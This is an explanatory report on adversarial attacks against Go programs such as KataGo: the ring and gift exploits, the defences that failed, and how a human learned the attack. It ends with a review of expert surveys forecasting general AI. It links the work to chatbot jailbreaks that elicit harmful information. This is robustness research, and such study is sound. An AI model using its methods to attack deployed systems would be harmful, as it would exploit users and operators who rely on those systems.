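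The particular position of the adversary's body mattered. Unfamiliarity alone did not explain the runner's failure, since a blocker that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of games. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, though it did worse against a normal blocker. The attack was less reliable in a sumo game, where falling over meant losing. The adversary knelt in the middle of the ring, which worked very well against one victim but less well than ordinary play against the other two.

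These robots were far from expert athletes, so stronger systems might not have had such weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker to play Go against a private replica of AlphaZero. It won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 search visits, according to Wang and colleagues. But nobody had tested the replica against people. Wang's team used several methods to estimate its strength, with results ranging from about 300th in the world to slightly better than the best human.

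### How the attack on KataGo worked

KataGo's strength was much less in doubt. David Wu released it in 2019, and many players and professionals use it to practise and to analyse their games. It learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and overtakes the best humans at around 128 visits a move. They expected it to be an unusually hard target because its opponents in training had also been trying to win.

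The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers could show KataGo's network any position and see its output, but the attack did not use the network's internal settings. KataGo was frozen, so it did not learn from its losses. Anyone who can run their own copy of a program can attack it under these conditions.

The adversary's network started with random weights and learned from games against KataGo instead of against itself. It trained only on its own turns, because copying KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo. At first it lost almost every game, but it could still learn from these losses because it was also trained to predict things like which player would own each point on the board at the end.

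The adversary's search also had to change. In self-play, a program can use its own network to guess the opponent's replies, since the opponent is a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues used KataGo's network for those replies instead. At each position *s* in the search:

- on the adversary's turn, follow the move *a* with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *u*(*s*, *a*), much as in AlphaGo;
- on KataGo's turn, draw a move at random from **p**(*s*), the probabilities that KataGo's own network gives.

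The adversary used a model of KataGo to look for moves that were bad against a good player but worked against KataGo. This model leaves out KataGo's search and therefore underestimates its strength. The team also tried a more exact version that ran KataGo's search at each of its turns, but this multiplied the computation by the number of visits. The simpler version worked well enough for most of the experiments.

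The adversary would have learned little from playing only the strongest version of KataGo, so the team started it against early, weak versions. It moved on to a later version each time it won more than half its games. Once the adversary reached the strongest network, the team let KataGo search, with a few visits per move at first and eventually 131,072.

### Winning by passing

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. The game ends when both pass in succession. Human players then agree on which stones could not have survived further play and remove them before counting. Computer programs usually need a rule that doesn't require agreement. Under the rule KataGo used here, only stones certain to be captured are removed before counting, and an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones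 of the other colour.

The first adversary used this rule to win 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner, let KataGo take most of the rest of the board and scattered a few stones there. A human would have considered those stones lost, but KataGo still needed to capture them for its territory to count. Instead KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the corner was enough to win. In 250 test games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by about 135 points on average, but it lost by about 86 when the adversary passed.

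Some people suspected that KataGo was following human etiquette and had lost on a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off its features for human-style play, and that it had trained under these rules more than any other set. The loss was real, but KataGo needed little search to avoid it. The adversary won only 15% of games when KataGo used eight visits, and none in the team's tests at 32 or more. When the team forbade KataGo to pass while it still had useful moves outside its secure territory, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

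### The ring that KataGo misjudged

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness.

Stones of one colour connected along the board's lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. The adversary starts with a small group inside an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds this group with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties while KataGo plays elsewhere. Eventually KataGo can no longer save the ring, and the adversary captures dozens of stones and wins the game.

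During most of such a game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed in detail, KataGo could still have saved its ring up to move 189 with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found.

Wu offered a plausible explanation in the discussion under a February 2023 online essay, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network has dozens of layers, and in each layer information can travel only from a point to its neighbours. A natural way for the network to count a group's liberties is therefore to pass running totals from stone to stone. This gives the correct answer for a straight chain, where each total stops at the end, but in a ring the totals can go around again, so the network can count the same liberties two or three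 times. A ring with six liberties might then look as safe as a group with twelve or eighteen.

Wu was over 70% confident that his theory was broadly right. KataGo's error usually disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring but kept the surrounded group and other important features. Wang and colleagues made similar changes to one or two stones and found that a few parts of the network responded strongly to whether the ring was complete. The essay's author doubted that Wu's theory fully explained the error, because KataGo could solve simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that those problems supported his theory because they contained no large ring.

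### Results against several programs

The adversary used 600 visits a move in all these matches. "Patched" means that KataGo was not allowed to pass early.

| Opponent | Opponent's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| KataGo, patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
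| KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |
| Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 142 | 3.5% |

The adversary's 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, because the adversary searched about 17,000 times less than its opponent, which used ten million visits per move. That much search took more than an hour a move on a powerful home computer.

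More search helped KataGo. In eight of ten positions where it had made its losing move at 1,600 visits, it found a winning move when given 500,000. But those games came from an adversary trained against less search, and the final adversary set deeper traps. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it, compared with 6.4 moves in the earlier games. In five positions from games at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits. This resembles the horizon effect that people exploited in early chess programs, except that the adversary learned by itself how far ahead the trap had to be.

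The adversary won and lost by large margins. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows eight of the games at ten million visits. The adversary won six of them by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5, on a board with 361 points. It gave up most of the board to build the ring, so it had little left if the capture failed.

Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. That is still a lot, because KataGo had used at least 15,881 days of work on a single high-end graphics processor. Much of the adversary's share went to running KataGo with large amounts of search, and the adversary needed less than 2% as many games as KataGo. An earlier version, trained with under 8% of KataGo's computing power, had already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

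The adversary used the same ring attack to win some games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either program. Its win rates look low, but it was still using KataGo's network to predict their moves, so its predictions were often wrong. In the discussion under the essay, a member of Wang's team pointed out that someone who scored 3.5% against the world's top-ranked player would be rated in the top 250.

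### A person learns the attack

The strongest evidence that the weakness was general came from Kellin Pelrine, a member of Wang's team and a strong amateur player. He studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by others that was then the strongest program on the Go server KGS. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

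Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and then nine stones, and won each time. Wang and colleagues estimate that a professional with a nine-stone start would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. A single nine-stone game is too little to estimate a win rate from, but the result is hard to explain as luck. Other players have since used the attack on several programs, including ELF OpenGo and the Chinese program FineArt.

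Pelrine's success also showed that a person could learn the plan and adapt it to different games and programs. The adversary's wins therefore did not depend on a long, exact sequence of moves that happened to trigger an error in one network. Such a sequence would probably stop working if the opponent varied a single reply. The plan still required a skilled player, because he had to keep his own groups alive and recognise when a capture was possible.

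### What happens to the rating

The Elo formula can be turned around to give the rating lead that a score implies. For an expected score *E*,

lead = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(*E* / (1 − *E*))

If *E* is 0.97, the lead is 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(32.3), or about 600 points. Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with 512 visits, on a scale where the best human was rated 3,845. KataGo's rating would be higher with 4,096 visits, so the adversary's results against it imply that the adversary's rating is above 5,100. The formula predicts that the best human would beat the adversary less than once in a thousand games.

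A novice on Wang's team beat the adversary. The team also let the public play it on KGS for a month, and over more than 2,300 games it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a novice's level. The comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary, because it used KataGo's network to predict human moves. But the team doubts that a better model of human play would have helped much, since the adversary did not do well even against some other versions of KataGo.

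The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. No single rating fits all three results. A rating of 5,100 would fit the games against KataGo but be far too high for the games against people. A compromise of 3,000 would fit neither, because it implies that the adversary almost always loses to KataGo and almost always beats novices.

KataGo's own rating still predicts its results well against players who try to play good Go, as nearly all of its opponents do. It does not predict its results against someone who knows the attack. By the same formula, Pelrine's 14 wins out of 15 put him about 460 points above the strongest program on the server, although his ordinary play had not improved by that much.

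Even the estimate that KataGo is superhuman depends partly on assuming transitivity. The team started from ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record against four leading professionals, then worked out KataGo's strength from games between programs. This is a reasonable way to estimate ordinary playing strength. There was also a reasonable argument that Go becomes more transitive as players improve, so a program at KataGo's level should rarely lose to weak players, but the adversary is a clear exception.

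In the team's tests, an early version of KataGo often survived attacks that beat much stronger versions. Like many human beginners, it made a lot of unnecessary defensive moves, and some happened to save its stones, though it apparently didn't recognise the danger any better than the stronger versions did.

### Was it a fair test?

KataGo could not learn during a match because the researchers had frozen it, whereas a human champion who lost to the same plan fourteen times would change something. Some of the adversary's success therefore came from this limitation. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter imagined attacking a simulated copy of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen that anyone could consult millions of times. The commenter thought it debatable whether a person who won with a trick found that way would really have beaten Carlsen.

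Nobody can freeze a human champion's play and train an opponent against it, so we don't know how exploitable it would be. According to the essay, a computer would probably find flaws in Carlsen's play, but only another top grandmaster could exploit them. This seems likely. People have blind spots, but it is hard to imagine a Go professional repeatedly letting a beginner capture half the board.

People usually deploy frozen systems. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a version and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. An attacker can then practise against an identical copy for as long as necessary. Developers can retrain the system after they discover an attack, as Wu began to do with KataGo in December 2022, but only after the attack has harmed its early victims.

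Another objection is that these positions hardly ever occur. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt appear naturally in less than 0.1% of games. They are so rare in professional play that one can make the Go news. Even if KataGo lost every such game, its overall score would fall by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. The weakness hardly matters to someone who uses KataGo to review their games.

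The rarity of these positions also explains why self-play did not remove the weakness, since learning to handle positions that almost never arise barely improves a network's results. But an opponent who wants such a position can produce one in nearly every game. The natural frequency of a failure is therefore a good guide to the risk only if nobody benefits from causing it.

A Go program can learn to count liberties correctly or in a way that fails on rings, and the two methods give the same answer in more than 99.9% of ordinary games. A long record of victories is therefore almost equally probable whichever method the program has learned, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The essay's author had been certain that programs this strong must have learned such a basic concept properly, but their victories gave little reason for that certainty.

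Wang and colleagues acknowledge a third objection, that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The results against several programs are weaker evidence against this than they appear, because those programs use similar networks and training methods and may all have the same flaw for the same reason. Wu did not know whether a different kind of network would avoid it. The earlier attacks on poker programs and simulated robots are more independent evidence, since those systems failed for other reasons. They make it unlikely that the general problem is confined to Go, but they don't show how common it is or how serious it would be in systems built for other tasks.

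### Is "superhuman" still a fair word?

The essay argues that Pelrine beat KataGo as fairly as any player beats another, even though he learned the attack from a computer. In its view, players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and the score is the same whether they learned them from a book, a friend or a computer. Chess players already prepare with computers, and nobody credits the computer for their wins. Pelrine still had to understand the attack and apply it to new positions by himself.

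Critics in the discussion thought the essay overstated the importance of the result, because a program very like KataGo had found the strategy using a substantial fraction of KataGo's computing budget. The essay had also described Go as no longer "solved", but its author changed the wording after readers objected that a solved game is one whose outcome under perfect play is known, which has never been true of Go.

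Both sides have a point, because "superhuman" can mean two things. KataGo's average-case play was superhuman and still is, since even leading professionals would almost never beat it without the attack. But many people also take "superhuman" to mean that no human can beat the program reliably, and in 2023 that was false. In the worst case, against this attack, KataGo played worse than an ordinary amateur, who would have seen the danger to the ring.

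The public had used KataGo for about three years before the attack, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. Almost everyone had tried to beat the program by playing well, and these weaknesses were much easier to find for an opponent that had never learned to play well. Players had found other flaws in such programs, including trouble with ladders and with one complicated opening sequence, and developers had dealt with them. That record could easily have suggested that only minor problems remained.

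## Attempts to repair the Go programs

There were good reasons to expect developers could fix the ring attack. They knew exactly what the flaw was, and a novice can easily learn to avoid it by capturing the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives other reasons why Go should favour the defender. An attacker can only make legal moves, and the best programs already play far better than people. Go is a zero-sum game, so learning to avoid a trap is part of learning to win. Image classifiers, by contrast, can become less accurate on ordinary pictures when developers train them to resist manipulated ones.

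Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and all three did poorly by both of the study's main standards. The first was whether an ordinary player could have taken over from the program at the critical moment and reliably done better. The second was how much computing power it took to train an adversary that beat the program, as a share of the power used to train the program itself. In principle this share never needs to exceed 100%, because repeating the program's whole training produces an equal opponent, which should win half the games.

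### Training on ring positions

David Wu, KataGo's developer, was the first to try a repair. Since December 2022, KataGo's training has started some self-play games from hand-written positions that already contain a ring. These made up 0.08% of games at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more examples. After two months, Wu wrote in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the network's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically and were still improving.

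The repair stopped the original adversary completely. But when researchers trained that adversary further against the repaired program, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This extra training used about 8% as much computing power as the program's own training. The adversary still won by capturing a ring of stones, though the ring was slightly different.

Researchers kept finding new attacks as Wu added positions to KataGo's training. One new ring adversary won 65% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Wu added positions from those games to the training in February 2024, and by May the adversary's win rate had fallen to 3%. Tseng's team then trained another adversary that builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits per move, about a thousand times as much search as the December network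 needed to play better than any human.

Training that last adversary took about 9% as much computing power as training KataGo, but most of this went into the earlier adversaries it was built on. The final stage took the equivalent of 293 days on a single graphics processor, compared with 41,511 for the KataGo network, or less than 1%. Once someone has a working adversary, training the next one can take very little computing power.

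Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use a ring. They started from an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned to build rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits, using 6% as much computing power as KataGo.

They called this the gift attack because KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The attack relies on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. After the adversary takes the two stones, KataGo needs to capture one stone back, but the rule forbids it. The adversary has arranged the position so that one of its dead groups then comes back to life. *Adversarial policies in Go* shows a game that looks normal for more than a hundred moves, with KataGo taking an early lead.

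KataGo's mistake is odd because its network receives an input marking the moves that superko forbids, and because the gift would not help KataGo even without the rule. Wu later found that older networks also misjudge these positions, so training on rings probably did not cause the problem. His February 2024 update fixed it, at least for this adversary, which lost all 200 test games against the May network. Even before the update, the adversary was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

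### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu did not want to sacrifice much ordinary playing strength, so he used few ring positions. Tseng and colleagues cared more about robustness and gave the 2022 version of KataGo more adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the current adversary until KataGo's results stopped improving, then froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it again. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

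In every round, KataGo with 256 visits soon beat the current adversary more than 95% of the time, and it continued to beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But it rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play very badly by normal standards. After the ninth round, the team trained the adversary once more, and it then won 59% of its games against the final version of KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this adversary took 26% as much computing power as training the final KataGo, counting KataGo's original training before the nine rounds.

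The final adversary had trained against every earlier version of the program, but a real attacker would probably see only the finished one. The team therefore also trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It learned its own way to build a ring, this time a long one, and won 81% of its games at 512 visits. By the same measure, it had used 5% as much computing power as the program it beat.

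The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With equal search, the final version lost 66% of its games to the 2022 network it had started from, a gap of about 115 rating points. This training traded strength for robustness, though Go may not require that trade-off in principle. Further rounds would also have needed a lot of computing power, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them.

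### A different kind of network

KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. A vision transformer lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly. If local processing caused the ring problem, a transformer might avoid it.

Tseng's team trained a transformer program from scratch, using only its own self-play games so that it could not learn KataGo's patterns of play. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, still won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

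A mixed design has given somewhat better results. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, and reports that this design greatly reduced the success of the original ring attack. Tseng and colleagues describe the mixed network as more robust but still vulnerable on a set of positions from the earlier attack. Results on those positions cannot establish how the network would do against an adversary trained specifically to beat it, the test that every other defence failed.

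### How much harder the attacks became

The table shows how often the main adversaries won when the defending program used different amounts of search. The adversaries always used 600 visits per move. The last column gives each adversary's total training as a share of the defending program's.

| Defending program | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Share of computing power |
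|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original ring | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Oblong ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newcomer | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

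The 467% figure for the transformer is misleading because the transformer had little training and the figure includes the adversary's extensive earlier training against KataGo. The adversary's extra training against the transformer took nearly three quarters as much computing power as training the transformer did. The 10% figure for the original adversary is a newer estimate than Wang and colleagues' 14%.

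*Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, concludes that attacks on the defended programs took more computing power to find. The adversary behind the oblong ring did use about 65% more than the original adversary. But KataGo had also trained for much longer by then, so the adversary's computing power as a share of KataGo's hardly changed. The new adversary that beat the nine-round program used less computing power than the original, though its attack was also weaker.

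Search now helps the defenders more, which is the clearer improvement. The new adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defending program searched eight times as much, whereas the original adversary still won 72% of its games against the undefended KataGo at ten million visits. More search is only a partial solution because, against the strongest adversaries, the defended programs needed a larger increase in search to win than they would have needed to beat copies of themselves.

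Press coverage can omit the conditions of a failure as well as those of a victory. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a reprinted news story from July 2024, reported the 91% and 81% win rates but not that KataGo was using only 512 visits in both cases. KataGo is superhuman at that setting, so the failures were real, but the story also left out that more search nearly stopped one of the attacks.

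In the same story, Wu called the best Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who led the research, said that if people cannot fix such a problem in Go, there is little prospect of soon fixing similar ones in chatbots, such as prompts that get them to give out harmful information. The experiments are good evidence that a simple repair may stop only the attacks it was designed for, but weaker evidence about what a large, sustained effort could achieve. KataGo's developers devoted well under 1% of its training games to the problem, and the resources needed to find new attacks limited Tseng's team to nine rounds.

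### Why new rings keep working

The rings in these attacks are nearly all the same to a person. They differ in size, location and the shape of the small group inside, but the defence is equally easy each time. The programs evidently did not learn what the rings have in common.

Wu suspects that KataGo's network double-counts liberties, and he compares this to a common programming mistake. A program that explores a set of connected points must record which ones it has already visited, or it may go around a loop forever. This record takes extra memory, and training puts little pressure on a network to keep one for something as rare as a large ring.

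Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause than the type of network. When a program plays its equal, neither side gains much by trying strange strategies, so both can learn the same mistaken way of judging whether a group is safe.

These explanations are largely compatible. The transformer results suggest that convolutional networks are not the whole problem, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. But the transformer also learned from self-play, where large rings were presumably just as rare, so that part of Wu's explanation could still be right.

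In the nine-round experiment, KataGo still beat the old adversaries, partly because its training data included games from every earlier round. One commenter in the 2023 discussion had expected a cycle instead, in which the defender would learn to avoid rings in one corner, the adversary would move to another, and the defender would forget the first lesson while learning the next. KataGo seems to have built up a list of particular rings to avoid without learning the general rule.

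Tseng and colleagues suggest finding more efficient ways to generate many different attacks, training against a varied population of opponents as AlphaStar did, or letting a program keep learning while it is under attack. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) trained agents for laser tag and car racing by choosing the opponent and the map or track together, favouring combinations in which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible performance. This directly addresses the lack of variety in self-play, but it is hard to know whether it would work for a program as strong as KataGo.

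### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has continued to improve. According to its training site, volunteers had contributed more than 95 million training games by July 2026, and the strongest rated network was released that April. The ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they do not measure how well KataGo would resist an adversary. Around August, KataGo released transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they made its Go analysis significantly stronger, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Tseng's results are a reason not to assume that switching to transformers also removed the ring problem.

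In August 2026, Lantz asked the American Go teacher Nate Morse in *Go Lives* whether the weakness remained. Morse said the familiar ring attack would no longer work and that the most obvious attacks were "sort of patched". He thought many other weaknesses probably existed, some much harder for people to understand, but considered them uninteresting because developers could train KataGo to handle each one. Such training had worked against the attacks known up to May 2024, but each repair had left room for another attack. Nobody seems to have published a test of a newly trained adversary against KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks. The 56% win rate against the May 2024 network is therefore the latest good measurement, and it may not describe the current program.

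In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) notes that he also had a time advantage. According to Morse, KataGo was not using its special handicap settings, and Shin did not use the ring attack. The result is evidence of KataGo's average-case strength when it gives a top player a head start, but it doesn't show how KataGo would do against an adversary.

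A proper test would need many adversaries. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) studied simulated robots whose observations an attacker could slightly alter. The training settings that produced the strongest attacker against one robot often worked badly against another, so a test with only a few attackers could make a robot look safer than it was. The study used 2,328 trained attackers for each robot, while earlier studies typically used 30 to 200.

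Tseng's team ran into the same problem in Go. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly, which made the versions of KataGo from those rounds look robust, but the final adversary beat all of them. Even if the current KataGo held up against one new adversary, it could still lose to another.

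## What expert forecasts did after the game victories

Newspapers and governments reacted strongly to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, but it seems to have had much less effect on AI researchers' forecasts of general AI. In several surveys since 2016, researchers have answered nearly the same question, and their average answer hardly changed during the main run of game victories. It changed sharply in 2023, after a year dominated by language models.

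### Seven weeks after the Seoul match

Katja Grace of AI Impacts led the first of these surveys in May and June 2016 (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). Her team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The respondents differed little from a sample of non-respondents in seniority or country of origin.

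The survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this, and others gave the chance within a fixed number of years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 45 years, in 2061. This is not the middle respondent's answer, although people often call it the median forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) combined the same answers differently and got 2058.

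The survey opened seven weeks after the match with Lee ended, so the 2061 figure already includes any effect of AlphaGo. Nobody had asked the same question just before the match. The nearest comparison is *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The question was about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much lower standard. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 19 surveys going back to 1972 and found that forecasts had shifted later since 2016. The stricter definition probably explains some of this shift. AlphaGo may still have brought researchers' forecasts forward a little, but there is no sign of a large effect.

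### Three more years of game victories

By autumn 2019, programs had also won famous matches at poker, Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Zhang's team then surveyed authors from the 2018 conferences. They contacted 2,652 people, received 524 responses and could use 296 of them for the forecasts. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, compared with the 2058 they had calculated for 2016.

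The 2019 question was also easier, because machines only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The threshold can make a large difference. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, and the median respondent saw even odds of automating 90% of human tasks in 25 years but 99% only in 50. The easier question should therefore have produced an earlier date, and since it did not, researchers may even have become more cautious.

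Zhang's team also surveyed the 2016 respondents again, using the original definition. This is the most direct test of whether game victories move forecasts, because it compares the same people's answers to the same question. For the 49 people they could match, the combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people the change was not statistically significant, but the forecast moved later, which does not fit the view that the victories made researchers expect general AI sooner.

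The 2019 respondents expected 13 of 18 specific milestones earlier than the 2016 group had. The 2016 group gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, while the 2019 group gave it an even chance by 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances in language processing may explain this difference. But respondents' dates for the milestones did not correlate significantly with their dates for human-level AI. Many researchers apparently do not base their forecasts of human-level AI on their forecasts for specific tasks.

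### The jump after ChatGPT

Grace's team repeated the original survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the results of all three rounds:

| Survey | Responses | Year with a 50% chance | Main results in the years before |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | AlphaGo's wins over Fan Hui and Lee Sedol |
| Summer 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | Wins at Go, poker, Dota 2 and StarCraft II; the language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM |
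| October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard and Claude |

The 2022 figure first appeared as 2059, and the team later corrected it slightly. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only about two years earlier over a period that included nearly all the famous game victories after AlphaGo's. Researchers also became less confident of a very early arrival, and the year with a 10% chance moved from 2025 to 2029.

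Then the 50% date moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The 2023 survey drew on five conferences and a journal instead of two conferences, but people who had published at the original two gave answers very similar to those of the whole sample. The timing strongly suggests, but does not prove, that language models were the main reason for the shift. 2023 also brought two widely signed open letters about AI risk and a lot of government attention. In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, which played the negotiation game Diplomacy at a strong human level, but ChatGPT appeared about a week later and attracted far more notice.

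Again, the general forecast did not track the forecasts for specific tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

A public result can also change a forecast without being strong evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has said that people sometimes update because they have thought the arguments through more carefully, not because of events. This tends to happen around big announcements because "the splashy events cause people to revisit their timelines". Alexander quotes him in *Through a Glass Darkly*, while discussing Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users cut their estimates for general AI most steeply in spring 2022, around the release of two papers by Google and DeepMind. A game victory could prompt the same rethinking, and a survey taken years later would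 not show why each person had changed their mind.

### How the surveys' own game questions fared

The 2016 survey also asked when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, several of them in games. Between 24 and 42 people answered each question below.

| Milestone | Expected in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of *Angry Birds* better than the best humans | 2019 | Not reached by June 2023 |
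| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | July 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | Not reached by June 2023 |
| Beat professional game testers on all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge | 2025 | March 2020 or not by June 2023, depending on the judge |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 2034 | Not reached by June 2023 |

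The Go question is the most revealing because it was about something AlphaGo had not done. Respondents read that Lee had probably played about 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo about a hundred million against itself. Only weeks after the match, they estimated that a program that could win with as little practice as a person was another 17.6 years away. They evidently did not take the victory as a sign that machines would soon learn as efficiently as people.

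The poker result came from Pluribus, a program by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University that beat top professionals at six-player Texas hold'em. Alexander and Zhang et al. both count the milestone as met. That is slightly generous, because Pluribus started every hand with the same number of chips, while players' stacks grow and shrink during a tournament.

Zhang and colleagues disagree with Alexander about whether the Atari milestone has been met. Zhang and colleagues say it was met by DeepMind's Agent57, which beat a standard human benchmark on the usual set of Atari games in March 2020. Alexander lists it as unmet, but summarises it as beating the best human players, a higher standard than the original question's, which was professional game testers. The StarCraft case is simpler to explain. AlphaStar reached the top league, but DeepMind stopped before showing that it could beat the very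 best players.

Even the expected dates depend on how the answers are combined. From the same 2016 answers, Grace and colleagues' figures put the Atari milestone in 2025, while Zhang and colleagues' method puts it in late 2033. For the Go question, Alexander gives a median of mid-2024, about ten years before the date in the table. Whether researchers seem to have been early or late about one of these games may therefore depend on the method used to average a few dozen answers.

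In a June 2023 review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Alexander found that the 2016 group had done surprisingly well. Its forecasts were too early for six milestones and too late for six others, and only *Angry Birds* fell outside the group's 90% range. AI has reached more of the milestones since that review.

The 2022 group did much worse. Nine milestones arrived before its median dates, eight of them before its 90% ranges began, and none arrived late. Three had already happened when the survey went out, including the poker milestone, which respondents predicted for 2027 even though Pluribus had won in 2019.

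Alexander considered whether respondents had taken the poker question for a trick, since it asked about something that had already happened. But they did just as badly on five milestones that ChatGPT met three months after the survey closed, which they had expected to take four to ten years. A simpler explanation is that many researchers had not followed results outside their own area, so game victories they had not heard of could not change their forecasts.

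He also suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds near or far enough, whatever the current date. If everyone did this, the forecast dates would have been six years later in 2022 than in 2016. The median milestone's date was three years later, about half that shift.

### The effect of the wording

Grace's surveys asked some people a second version of the main question: when would every *occupation* be fully automatable? An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. But the answers were far apart:

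| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* does not settle on a reason. Before answering, people who got the second version considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions were to consider only feasibility.

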